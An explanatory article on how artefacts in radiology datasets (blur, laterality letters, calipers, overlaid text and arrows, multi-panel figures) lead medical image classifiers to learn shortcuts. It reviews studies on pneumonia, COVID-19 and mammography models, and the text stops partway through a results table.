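# Blur, overlaid markings and multi-panel images in radiology datasets: how they mislead medical AI models

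## The artefacts, and how a model can come to depend on them

Radiology is the branch of medicine that makes and interprets images of the inside of the body, such as X-rays (radiographs), ultrasound, CT and MRI scans. To train computer models, researchers collect thousands of these images and pair each with a label such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Hospitals and journals made the images for other purposes, and the files often contain artefacts. An artefact is anything in a stored image that does not come from the patient's anatomy or disease. The main artefacts in radiology datasets are blur, markings laid over the image, and several scans combined in one file.

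A model can learn to rely on an artefact instead of the disease if the artefact appears more often in images with the disease than in images without it. An artefact that is equally common in both groups does not help predict the disease, but it can still hide or distort the features the model should learn. Which of these happens depends largely on who introduced the artefact and why.

### Where the artefacts come from

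A breast ultrasound image of a dark oval mass might have four small crosses on the edge of the mass and, in a corner, text such as "LEFT 2:00 4 CM FN", meaning left breast, two o'clock position, four centimetres from the nipple. The crosses are calipers, which the sonographer (the person operating the scanner) places so that the machine can compute the distance between them. Both the crosses and the text are overlaid markings, a term that covers any text, arrow, circle, caliper or marker visible in the pixels. *BUSClean*, by Bunnell, Hung and colleagues (2024), describes software for cleaning breast ultrasound collections. They report that one image can also contain notes on symptoms, coloured blood flow and a readout of the machine's settings. In their own hospital data, the information stored alongside the image was not enough to find these things, so the software had to examine the pixels.

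Sonographers have good reasons for adding these markings. According to Bunnell and colleagues, the American College of Radiology's reporting system for breast ultrasound calls for the side, the clock position, the orientation of the probe, the distance from the nipple and the identity of the staff. The College's *ACR–SPR–SRU Practice Parameter for the Performance and Interpretation of Diagnostic Ultrasound Examinations* states that measurements should generally accompany any departure from normal size, so calipers are associated with abnormality. In pregnancy, measurements are routine. ISUOG (2019), the international society for ultrasound in obstetrics and gynaecology, recommends measuring the fetal head, abdomen and thigh bone from 14 weeks, and clinicians estimate the baby's weight from the results.

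The usual marking on a radiograph is a laterality marker, an L or R that shows the patient's left or right side. The body is nearly symmetrical, and a few people's organs are mirror-reversed, so anatomy alone cannot establish which side is which. *Determining the anatomical site in knee radiographs using deep learning* cites the case of a premature baby with a collapsed lung whose radiograph lacked a marker. Doctors opened the wrong side of the chest, and the baby died. Radiographers either place a small lead letter in the X-ray beam or add a digital letter afterwards. The 2014 statement *Use of anatomical side markers*, from Britain's professional body, the Society of Radiographers, treats the letter in the beam as best practice, partly because any radiograph may be used as evidence in court. Staff initials often appear beside the letter. Under the University of Toledo's hospital policy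 *Image Marking* (2023), everyone involved in a case faces disciplinary action if the radiographs lack initials.

A figure in a medical journal might show a CT slice with a white arrow pointing at a tumour in panel A, an MRI of the same patient in panel B, and a microscope picture of the tissue in panel C. The publisher stores all three as one file. This is called a multi-panel or compound figure, and each part is a sub-image. About 40 to 60% of figures in biomedical articles have several panels, according to a count cited in *Compound Figure Separation of Biomedical Images* (2022). *Scientific Domain Knowledge Improves Vision-Language Fundus Models* (2026) defines a panel as a part that has its own letter, number or position in the caption and may itself contain several images.

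The arrows also come from journal figures. The journal *Applied Radiology* tells authors to annotate every image in a figure fully, with marks such as arrows and circles. The Radiological Society of North America's *Guidelines for Writing Figure Legends*, written for one of its case collections, also require annotation, but authors must add it on the collection's platform and may not upload images that are already marked. When journals leave an arrow in the pixels, it usually sits on or beside the lesion, so it attracts developers of vision-language models, which learn from images together with text such as captions or reports. *From Panel to Pixel* (2025), for instance, uses arrows, circles and stars to locate the region a caption describes. A caption may also describe only one panel while the model receives all of them, and this mismatch can corrupt training.

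Clinics also produce side-by-side images, as when a sonographer stores two views of a lesion in one frame with a hard line down the middle. Bunnell and colleagues point out that the two halves can instead show different lesions, one cancerous and one benign, under a single label.

Blur is the loss of fine detail in an image. It can come from movement, as when an intensive care patient breathes during a chest X-ray and the diaphragm smears into a grey band, or from later handling of the file, such as shrinking it. The American College of Radiology's *ACR–SPR–STR Practice Parameter for the Performance of Chest Radiography* limits the standard adult exposure to 40 milliseconds. The College's *ACR–SPR–STR Practice Parameter for the Performance of Portable (Mobile Unit) Chest Radiography* (2022) accepts 100 milliseconds for mobile machines brought to the bedside, and recommends them for patients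 who are critically ill or whose condition prevents a trip to the X-ray room. So the patients least able to keep still may get the longer exposure. Both standards call for a repeat when an image is too poor to use, so the blur that remains in hospital archives is presumably mostly mild.

### What training rewards

An image classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes in the brightness of every pixel and returns a score between 0 and 1, the model's estimate of the probability of disease. During training, a program computes a penalty for each labelled image. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and 2.30 if it was 0.1. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the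 average loss, and goes through the collection many times.

Nothing in this procedure refers to lungs or tumours. Any pattern in the pixels that lowers the loss will do.

Suppose a hospital supplies 1,000 diseased and 1,000 healthy images, and a particular style of letter marker appears on 700 of the diseased images and 300 of the healthy ones. A model that has learned nothing assigns every image a disease probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.693. A model that assigns 0.7 to marked images and 0.3 to unmarked ones, without using the anatomy, reduces the loss to 0.611. Training will therefore tend to strengthen the weights that respond to the marker, at least until the model finds a better predictor. If the marker had appeared on 500 images in each group, it could not have lowered the loss.

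A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the evidence the model is meant to use. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025), following earlier work by Geirhos and colleagues, emphasises that a rule based on such a feature works on data like the training data but fails elsewhere. Its example is a cow detector that has learned to detect grass. Bunnell and colleagues use an older name, the "clever Hans effect", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner for cues.

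### The marker example in numbers

The usual measure of a diagnostic model is the AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

Let a marker appear in a share p1 of diseased images and p0 of healthy ones, and let a model give a high score to every marked image and a low score to every unmarked one. Draw one image from each group. The model ranks the pair correctly when only the diseased image has the marker, which happens with probability p1(1 − p0). It ranks the pair wrongly when only the healthy image has it, with probability p0(1 − p1). Otherwise the scores tie. Adding the correct pairs to half the ties gives

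AUC = 0.5 + (p1 − p0)/2.

With p1 = 0.70 and p0 = 0.30, the model ranks 49% of pairs correctly and 9% wrongly, and ties on 42%, so the AUC is 0.49 + 0.42/2 = 0.70. The AUC is also the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of diseased cases a model flags against the share of healthy cases it flags. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) defines this curve by joining the observed points with straight lines from (0,0) to (1,1). A single marker contributes one point in between, (p0, p1), and the formula above gives the area under the two resulting segments.

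The same model, with no weight changed, then meets images from other places:

| Source of the test images | p1 | p0 | AUC of the marker-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training hospital | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| A hospital that marks both groups alike | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A hospital with the opposite habit | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The top row shows why shortcuts are easy to miss. Developers normally hold back some of their images for testing, but these come from the same hospital with the same habits, so the model scores 0.70 on them too and appears to have learned something medically relevant. In the bottom row, where the correlation reverses between training and test data, the model does worse than chance. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) builds its comparison of remedies around this kind of reversal.

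In practice, most models will combine the marker with some real signs of disease, so their AUC will move less than the table suggests. A model can also use the marker's absence, which would raise the score if healthy patients had the marker more often in training. The size of the gap between p1 and p0 therefore matters, whichever is larger. The shortcut also requires the network to detect the marker, and later experiments show that networks can read laterality letters. A model is more likely to learn the shortcut if the disease is harder to see than the marker.

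If every radiograph carries a letter, as radiographers' rules require, then p1 = p0 = 1 and the presence of a letter gives no information about disease. But a network also detects the letter's shape, brightness and position, so p1 and p0 have to be counted separately for lead and digital letters. *A clinical audit of anatomical side marker use* (Chung, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) found a marker on 99% of 421 radiographs at an Australian children's hospital. Radiographers met the best-practice standard, a lead letter in the beam, on 23.5% of images from the X-ray department and on none of the 56 they took with portable machines. In interviews, they explained that lead letters are awkward to use with tiny, distressed or infectious patients. The shares of lead and digital letters may well differ between sicker and healthier children.

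### Confounds and noise

The portable machine in that example is a confound, a factor linked to both the look of the image and the label. Patients who need a bedside radiograph tend to be sicker, and their images tend to have digital letters and perhaps more blur. A model that raises its score for a digital letter is using a shortcut, because the letter is a sign of a bedside image rather than of disease. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2023) give portable-machine markers on intensive care films as a standard case in *“Shortcuts” Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence*. Disease can also produce the artefact directly. Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) note in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* that MRI scans can show movement because the patient has a Parkinson's tremor, or has dementia and cannot follow the instruction to lie still.

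When p1 = p0, the artefact is noise that has no relation to the label. It is less harmful than a shortcut, but it can only hide or distort the evidence. A letter may cover the top of a lung. Blur removes fine detail from diseased and healthy images alike, and that detail may be the only visible sign of a small fracture. The dividing line in a two-view ultrasound frame doesn't show any tissue, but the network still has to process it.

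In a small dataset, a model can also learn an association that arose by chance. For example, a marker unrelated to disease might happen to appear on more of the diseased images in a set of 60, and the model can memorise that pattern. Lin and colleagues distinguish this fault, overfitting, from shortcut learning. Adding more images from the same hospital will remove a chance association, but not one produced by the hospital's usual practice, because the new images will show it too.

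### A valid cue for one task, a shortcut for another

Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the model's task. A chest tube drains air from around a collapsed lung (a pneumothorax). Doctors often order bedside radiographs to check the tube's position, and a model built for that task has to use the tube. But when the task is to detect pneumothorax, the tube shows that somebody has already found and treated one, and both Lin et al. and Banerjee et al. list it among the known shortcuts. A model that depends on it will do best on patients who have already been diagnosed, and may miss the untreated patient in the emergency room.

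Calipers on fetal scans work the same way. ISUOG's scheme for scoring the quality of a measurement image gives one point for correctly placed calipers, out of six for a head or abdomen image and four for a thigh bone image. A model that grades images by this scheme has to look at the calipers, but a model that recognises which part of the fetus is in view should not, because, as Lin and colleagues point out, it may have to sort images during the examination, before the sonographer has placed any. In breast ultrasound, Bunnell and colleagues warn that a model trained to find lesions on images with crosses on the lesion's edge may learn only to fill in the outline between the crosses.

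A model can usually rely on a feature if the feature will be there when the model is used, and would be there even if nobody yet knew the answer. A caliper on a lesion meets neither condition when the task is to find the lesion, because someone has to find the lesion before placing the caliper.

### What each kind of study can establish

The simplest study is a dataset inspection, in which researchers count how often an artefact appears with each label and so estimate p1 and p0. A large gap between them shows that a model could have used the artefact as a shortcut, but not that any model did.

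An external test runs a trained model on images from a hospital or other source not used in training. It shows whether the model still performs well, but it is poor at explaining a drop in performance. The other hospital differs in its scanners, patients and labelling as well as in its markers, and any of these could be responsible.

In a paired edit test, researchers compare a model's output on an image with its output on the same image after changing only the artefact. Some pairs come from clinical practice. Lin and colleagues recorded ultrasound examinations in which the sonographer froze the picture and then added text and calipers, so the frames before and after show identical anatomy. More often, researchers remove the marking by inpainting, which replaces it with pixels estimated from the surroundings. If the model outlines organs, they can compare its two outlines using the Dice coefficient,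 which is twice the area the outlines share divided by the sum of their areas and ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. A change in output shows that the model depends on the marking, provided the edit left no traces of its own. Researchers can also add an artefact to the training images in chosen proportions to test whether a given gap between p1 and p0 is enough to create the dependence.

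Other studies examine the trained model itself, commonly with a heat map, or saliency map, which shows the image regions that most influenced the output. A heat map can reveal a shortcut that nobody thought to test for. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) emphasises that the cue may be one people cannot see. A heat map is easy to interpret when it highlights a letter in the corner of the image, but blur covers the whole image, so there is no particular region to highlight.

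Benchmarks are fixed sets of test questions that developers use to compare vision-language models. Audits of benchmarks check whether arrows, text or stacked panels on the test images give the answer away or obscure it. Finally, in comparisons of curation, researchers train the same model on cleaned and uncleaned versions of a collection to measure how much the cleaning helped and sometimes what useful information it removed.

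## Dataset inspections and tests at other hospitals

### Skin markers and implants on mammograms

Staff taking a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) sometimes stick small markers on the skin that show up white in the image. A circle marks a mole, and a triangle marks a lump that someone can feel. Like the calipers on a breast ultrasound image, the triangle is added after a person has already found something.

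In *Radio-opaque artefacts in digital mammography*, Schueppert, Glocker and Roschewitz (2024) labelled by hand 22,012 images from EMBED, a public collection of 398,458 mammograms from Emory University. They found circular markers on 22% of the images, breast implants on 8%, spot compression equipment on 6%, triangular markers on 5%, and devices such as pacemakers on 1%. Spot compression equipment surrounds a small suspicious region so that radiologists can see it enlarged. The percentages do not describe the whole collection, because the team started from a random subset and then used a model to search for more examples of each artefact.

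To cover the remaining images, they trained a network on the hand-labelled ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on images with and without the artefact, was above 98% for every type of artefact. It found at least one artefact in 22% of images in the full collection. The team then split the counts by screening result. "Non-negative" means any result other than a clear normal, including benign findings. The last column below gives the AUC of a model that relies only on that one artefact, calculated from their counts with the previous section's formula.

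| Artefact | Share of non-negative images | Share of normal images | AUC of the artefact alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot compression | 28.2% | 2.2% | 0.63 |
| Triangle | 7.7% | 1.3% | 0.53 |
| Circle | 7.4% | 10.5% | 0.48 |
| Implant | 2.2% | 3.0% | 0.50 |
| Device | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.50 |

Spot compression is the obvious danger, since radiologists use it to re-examine suspicious findings. EMBED has a tag for it, but Schueppert and colleagues judged the tag unreliable, and their detector found 756 images that it had missed, only about 2% of the 34,104 compression images the detector flagged. Relying on the tag would do little harm in estimating how common spot compression is, but would leave several hundred of these images in a training set that was meant to exclude them. EMBED has no tags for skin markers, implants or devices.

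The team also trained a model to separate normal from non-negative mammograms, leaving out the spot compression images. Its AUC was 0.86 overall, 0.86 on images with no artefact and 0.86 on images with circles. The AUC was lower on images with triangles (0.79), devices (0.83) and implants (0.72). When the team applied one cut-off to every image, the model classified images with triangles as positive almost regardless of the true result.

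A model that had learned to raise its score for a triangle would behave this way, but patients with a triangle have a lump, and the model may be responding to the lump. Only a paired edit test could distinguish these explanations, and this study did not include one. Implants are slightly more common on normal images, so they could not have served as a sign of abnormality, but they reduced the model's performance more than any other artefact and also produced many false alarms. An implant hides tissue and looks unlike anything in most of the training images, so it resembles noise more than a shortcut. An inspection that looked only for large differences in how common each artefact is on normal and abnormal images would have missed implants.

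### Text on breast images, and chest drains

Text typed onto an image can also be associated with the label. In *Shortcuts in Public Medical Image Datasets*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Skovdal and colleagues trained a model to classify breast cancer on public images and measured an AUC of 0.78. After they removed the images that contained text, the AUC fell to 0.682, a loss of about a third of the model's advantage over chance. They made a similar comparison for pneumothorax and the chest drains used to treat it. The model scored 0.93 on the baseline set, 0.96 on images with drains and 0.89 on images without.

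They conclude that models use text and drains as shortcuts, which is probably right, since operators type notes beside things they have noticed. However, removing images that contain text or drains also changes the mix of patients. Lesions that attract a note may be larger and easier to detect, in which case even a model that ignored the text would do worse without them. Similarly, the untreated pneumothoraces that remain after images with drains are removed may be smaller. Under either explanation, the lower score is the relevant one for a hospital that wants to find undiagnosed disease.

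### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) reported the best-known test at other hospitals in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They gathered 158,323 chest radiographs from three American sources: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. They trained the same type of network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images, and on both together, then measured each network's AUC on patients it had not seen. They used no Indiana images to train the pneumonia models.

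| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The jointly trained model had an AUC of 0.733 on NIH patients and 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients, but 0.931 on the two groups combined. AUC measures how often a model scores a diseased patient above a healthy one, and combining the groups adds only pairs in which the two patients come from different hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the collected Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so a model that can recognise the hospital will rank most of those pairs correctly without using any information from the lungs.

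The formula from the previous section also applies with "comes from Mount Sinai" in place of the marker. About 91% of the pneumonia images and 20% of the others came from Mount Sinai, which gives an AUC of 0.86. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 on their test images by ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate.

Pooling the training data does not seem to have made the model worse, since its score of 0.815 at Indiana was the highest that any of the three models reached there. Its earlier score of 0.931 came from pooled test data, which made it look much better than it was. The Indiana comparison is imprecise, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval around 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

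To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the team built five artificial training sets. Each had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on the two hospitals pooled | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
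| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model did better on familiar hospitals as the hospital became more predictive of the label, and the balanced set was the only one whose score stayed about the same at Indiana. The intervals for Indiana are again wide and overlap from row to row, so the ordering within the last column is weaker evidence than the gap between the last two columns. This part of the study is a controlled experiment, so unlike the natural comparisons, it supports the causal claim that a difference in disease rates between sources is enough to make a network use the source.

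### How a network recognises the hospital

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify which hospital system an image came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Heat maps highlighted the corners of the image, particularly the metal laterality marker, which often looked different from one hospital to another.

The model did not need the marker to identify the hospital, though. The researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions and measured how confidently the model could identify the hospital from each region alone. On average, 35.7 of the 49 regions were enough for at least 95% certainty. Most of these regions contain no marker, so the images must also differ between hospitals in some more general way, perhaps in their processing or file compression. Covering the letters would therefore have removed only the cue that a person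 notices.

Using data from a single hospital does not solve the problem either. A network correctly classified all 6,254 test images from Mount Sinai's bedside radiographs as inpatient or emergency department. Pneumonia was more common in the inpatient group (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers later learned that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed and with distinctive text giving the side of the body and the use of a portable machine. They noticed these differences only when they looked through the images by hand.

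The sources also differed in ways unrelated to the look of the images. Mount Sinai used a looser labeling rule than the others, counting a case as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Most of its patients were inpatients too ill to travel to the X-ray department, whereas all of Indiana's were outpatients. Any of these differences could lower a model's score at another hospital even if the model had learned only signs of lung disease.

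### COVID-19 collections built from separate sources

In 2020, researchers trying to detect COVID-19 had few images of it. Many took their positive images from one place and their negative images from another, which is the extreme case of the Mount Sinai and NIH problem. If every positive image has some property of its source and no negative image has it, then p1 = 1 and p0 = 0, and a model that detects only that property scores a perfect AUC of 1.0 on new images from the same sources.

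Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed the field up to October of that year. Of the 2,212 studies their search returned, 61 passed screening for relevance and quality, and they judged none of those models to be of potential clinical use. Of the 37 deep learning papers, 29 had no external test. One paper claimed an external test, but its external collection already contained both training collections. Several others compared COVID-19 patients with children, so a model could have learned to tell adults from children.

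Part of the problem was that researchers could not tell what their datasets contained. Alderman, Charalambides and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing transparency gaps in publicly available COVID-19 datasets*, found that many collections reused images from older ones without a clear record of their origin, and that some included old X-rays of children without acknowledging it. *Biases associated with database structure for COVID-19 detection in X-ray images* describes one source that lists 31 images under a single patient, although they apparently come from different people. That analysis also counts an attribute as biased whenever the collection gives no information about it, so its tallies measure the risk of a shortcut, not the harm from one.

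DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested what models do with such data. They followed the approach of the published models, taking 408 positive radiographs from an online repository that gathers images from journal figures and websites, and negatives from the NIH collection of 112,120 images. For comparison, they built a second set from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 positive images from the regional hospital system and 96,270 negative ones from a single hospital. They expected fewer accidental differences between the classes in this set because both came from one region and one research team had published them.

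The model trained on the first set did well on held-out images from that set but lost half of its performance on the Spanish images. Unexpectedly, the model trained on the Spanish set also did well on Spanish images and badly on the first set. The Spanish positives came from several hospitals and the negatives from one, and the two groups dated from different periods, which apparently left enough differences for the model to exploit.

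DeGrave and colleagues then tested other explanations for the loss. Simpler models might learn fewer irrelevant details, but a smaller network and a logistic regression showed the same gap. The label might also have changed meaning, because journals tend to publish clear cases, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs. The gap remained when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

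### Heat maps, altered images and swapped markers

To find out which parts of the images the models were using, the same team computed heat maps. Their method blends a reference image, here a COVID-19-negative radiograph, step by step into the image under study and records how strongly each pixel affects the output at each step. A pixel's importance is the total of these effects, averaged over many references. Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted the laterality markers, whose style differed between the positive and negative sources, and the arrows and other annotations that appeared only in the repository built from journal figures. Others highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart.

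A heat map shows which pixels matter but not what about them matters, so the team trained two image-translation networks, one to make negative radiographs look positive and the other to do the reverse. A separate network was trained to spot the fakes, which made the translations more convincing. Translating an image to the other class and back also had to restore the original, which discouraged needless changes. The translators darkened or whitened the lungs, as expected if they had picked up real signs of COVID-19, but they also frequently added or removed laterality markers and annotations and changed the brightness at the borders. The COVID-19 classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class.

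Since a translated image differs from the original in many ways at once, the team also swapped only the laterality markers between one positive and one negative radiograph, leaving the lungs unchanged. The positive image's score fell by 5.63 in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds that the model gives to COVID-19), so its odds fell by a factor of about 280. The negative image's score rose by 13.85, so its odds rose by a factor of about a million.

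Pasting any rectangle into a radiograph might disturb a network, so the researchers repeated the exchange with 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score by more. This control rules out the pasting itself as the cause, but it may not rule out the effect of a bright, sharp-edged object, since most random patches would contain only tissue or black background. However, a general disturbance would not obviously push one image towards COVID-19 and the other away from it, as the swap did. The main limitation is that the published figures describe a single pair of images, so they show that a marker can dominate the output but not how often it does.

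Another edit involved no markings. The patients' shoulders tended to be at the very top of the positive images and a little lower in the negative ones. When the team moved a negative image's shoulder region up to the top corners, the log-odds rose by 6.57, again more than for nearly all of the random patches.

### Why a score drops at another hospital

The swap shows that the markers influenced the model, but not how much of the lost performance they caused. Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022) took a different view of the cause in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*. They compared a single-source set from Valencia with a mixed set. In the Valencia set, both classes came from the same hospitals and each patient had a laboratory test on the day of the X-ray. The mixed set drew its negatives from one public collection and its positives from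 five others.

Recall is the share of COVID-19 images that a model detects, and precision is the share of its positive predictions that are correct. Networks trained on the mixed set had a precision of at least 0.96 on new images from that set. On the Valencian images, their precision fell to between 0.55 and 0.61, and their recall to between 0.41 and 0.55. Networks trained on the Valencian set had a precision of only 0.65 to 0.76 on images from that set, but they performed about as well on the mixed images.

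Dhont and colleagues also trained networks on positives from one set and negatives from the other, then tested them with the sources reversed. The reversed test is a real version of the hypothetical hospital with the opposite habit in the previous section's table. One network, trained on mixed-set positives and Valencian negatives, caught 94% of the positives in its own test set. It caught only 5% when the positives came from Valencia and the negatives from the mixed set, so it had evidently learned to recognise where an image came from.

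They then blacked out everything outside the lungs, before both training and testing, so that no letter or annotation in the margins could help. Networks trained on the mixed set still scored about as well at home and still did much worse in Valencia. The authors conclude that the bias comes from differences in overall pixel values, such as contrast and noise, and not from text or symbols. (Sharpness is another such difference, and the section on blur takes it up.)

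The experiment does not fully support that conclusion, because a network trained without the text will use the next best cue, and its success does not show which cue the original network used. For two of the four networks, recall in Valencia rose after the blackout, from 0.48 to 0.64 and from 0.55 to 0.71, which suggests that those two had been relying partly on something outside the lungs. Together with DeGrave's swap, these results make it more likely that the images contained several cues to their source, so a network may use the letters when they are present and perform nearly as well without them.

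Del Tejo Catalá, Salvador Igual and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients*, ran the opposite test and removed the lungs from the images. A pneumonia model should then do no better than chance, an AUC of 0.5. It reached about 0.88 on the Spanish collection PadChest, 0.79 on the collection that the Radiological Society of North America labelled for a public competition, and 0.74 on Stanford's CheXpert. The shape of the removed region might have revealed the diagnosis, because lungs with pneumonia have blurrier borders and are harder to outline, but removing plain rectangles instead gave similar results on PadChest.

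The remaining signal may not all be artefact, because the area around the lungs shows the heart, the ribs and the patient's posture, which may look different in a severely ill patient. But the test does show that a good AUC on these collections is no evidence that the model has examined the lungs. The researchers also reproduced the mixing problem by adding 424 COVID-19 images from the online repository to 4,878 healthy images from CheXpert, and found that hiding the lungs made little difference to the score.

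*A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* (Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues, 2024) is the cleanest attempt to separate the effect of a new hospital from the effect of a new X-ray machine. The study trained a COVID-19 model on 300 images from one type of Fujifilm machine at a Spanish hospital, then tested it at a second hospital on images from the same type of machine and from Carestream and General Electric machines. Compared with the test at the first hospital, the AUC was lower by 0.098 on the second hospital's Fujifilm images, 0.189 on its Carestream images and 0.335 on its General Electric images, where the model did no better than chance.

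The researchers attribute the last and largest loss to the detector. The General Electric machine converts X-ray exposure into brightness on a linear scale, while the other two use a logarithmic one. With only one linear machine, the study can't separate the effect of the scale from that of the machine's other characteristics, and each test set held only 94 images. The study does show that a model can fail completely for reasons other than letters or arrows. When the researchers grouped the test images by the features the network had extracted, the groups matched the three makes of machine, not the diagnosis, even after the margins containing the metal markers were cropped out.

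### Beer, beans and knees

In a 2024 study in *Scientific Reports*, a team at Dartmouth Health in New Hampshire chose a task with no medical content, so that any success would need an explanation. According to ZME Science, Brandon Hill, Peter Schilling and a colleague trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays from a long-running American study of arthritis to predict whether the patient avoided beer or refried beans. The networks were 73% accurate for beer and 63% accurate for beans. Those figures are hard to judge without knowing how many patients avoided each, because a network that always gave the more common answer might score as well.

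The networks identified the clinic where the X-ray was taken in 98.2% of cases, the patient's sex in 98.7% and race in 92.1%. According to ZME Science, the placement of labels and the blacked-out boxes that hide patient details may indicate the clinic. Diet varies by region, sex and background, so a network that can detect these could use them to predict diet, even though a knee does not show whether someone dislikes beans. Some of these cues are artefacts and others, such as sex, are visible in the bones, but the scores do not measure how much each kind contributed.

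The researchers tried to remove the unwanted cues, with little success. Dartmouth Health quotes Hill as saying that a network prevented from learning one cue will learn another it had ignored. This agrees with the blackout experiment on COVID-19 images. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a later article on the language people use about AI, adds that the heat maps accompanying the bean predictions were just as spurious as the predictions. A highlighted region on a heat map therefore doesn't prove that the region contains real evidence.

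### Shortcuts that work at other hospitals too

Testing a model at another hospital is a demanding check, but it only catches shortcuts that differ between the two hospitals. If sicker patients everywhere get their X-rays in bed, a model that recognises bedside images will do well everywhere. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* explains how this applies to COVID-19. Patients with severe illness usually lie down and the beam passes through them from front to back, whereas healthier patients stand and it passes from back to front. The resulting images look different, and this difference tracks severity at any hospital that follows the usual practice.

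DeGrave and colleagues tested whether such cues would carry over by training networks to recognise the direction of the beam and the patient's sex. Both abilities transferred well between their American and Spanish collections. In both collections, the patient's position also differed in the same way between positives and negatives. Their external test therefore probably overstated the models' performance, because the Spanish collection shared some of the American collection's accidental differences. They infer that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of COVID-19, since half of it was lost at the new hospital and part of the rest depended on cues like these. They measured the loss but only argued that the rest depended partly on such cues, so "a minority" is a reasonable estimate rather than a measured result.

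Zech and colleagues likewise warned that a model that depends on drains and portable machines might keep its score across hospitals but still be of little use to doctors.

These experiments are several years old. Zech's and DeGrave's teams both used DenseNet-121, a network of about seven million weights, which is small by current standards, and Zech's team shrank every radiograph to 224 by 224 pixels. The exact AUCs would probably differ with newer models, but the problem itself is less likely to be limited to older ones, since DeGrave and Dhont found it in every type of network they tried. According to *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 toolkit for detecting shortcuts, large pre-trained models can pass on their shortcuts to every later task built on them.

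*Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, an overview from June 2026, describes a model that Anderson and colleagues trained on 341,355 examinations from 15 American hospitals and clinics. It performed about as well as expert readers on 20,000 further studies. Training on many sites should weaken any cue specific to one of them, provided that disease rates do not differ too much between the sites. But if the 20,000 studies came from the same 15 sites, this was an internal test, which would not reveal a shortcut common to those sites. The overview also notes that it is hard for outsiders to check models trained on private archives.

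*Codebook-guided multi-cue normality modeling for pulmonary CT anomaly detection*, a September 2026 study, combined lung CT scans from several public collections. It repeated its main comparison within one collection that contained normal scans, COVID-19 and ordinary pneumonia, and the model could still tell them apart. The paper nonetheless states that it cannot exclude source bias, because most of the normal training scans came from that one collection and several of the disease collections had no normal scans. To settle the question, it calls for scans from several hospitals, each contributing both healthy and diseased patients under overlapping scanning protocols, and for tests that leave out one source at a time.

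## Experiments that cover, remove or isolate text and measurement marks

To separate the effect of letters or calipers from other differences between hospitals, researchers have to change the marks and leave the rest of the image unchanged. A paired edit test does this to the test images only, and measures how much an existing model relies on the marks. If researchers also edit the training images and train a new model, its score shows how well a network can do the task without the marks. The two results can differ, because a model may rely heavily on marks even if a network trained without them does the task well.

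### Letters and initials on bone radiographs

Paul Yi of the University of Maryland and his collaborators tested how the lettering on radiographs (side markers and staff initials) affects a model that looks for abnormalities in the upper limb. According to Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels*, they used 40,561 radiographs from MURA, a public collection from Stanford, to train three copies of DenseNet-121. They trained one on the original images, one on the images with a black box over the lettering, and one on only the lettering, cut out of the images. A radiologist who specialises in bones and joints then examined heat maps of 500 test images.

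| What the network saw | AUC | What the heat maps emphasised |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.844 | Lettering, in 89% of maps |
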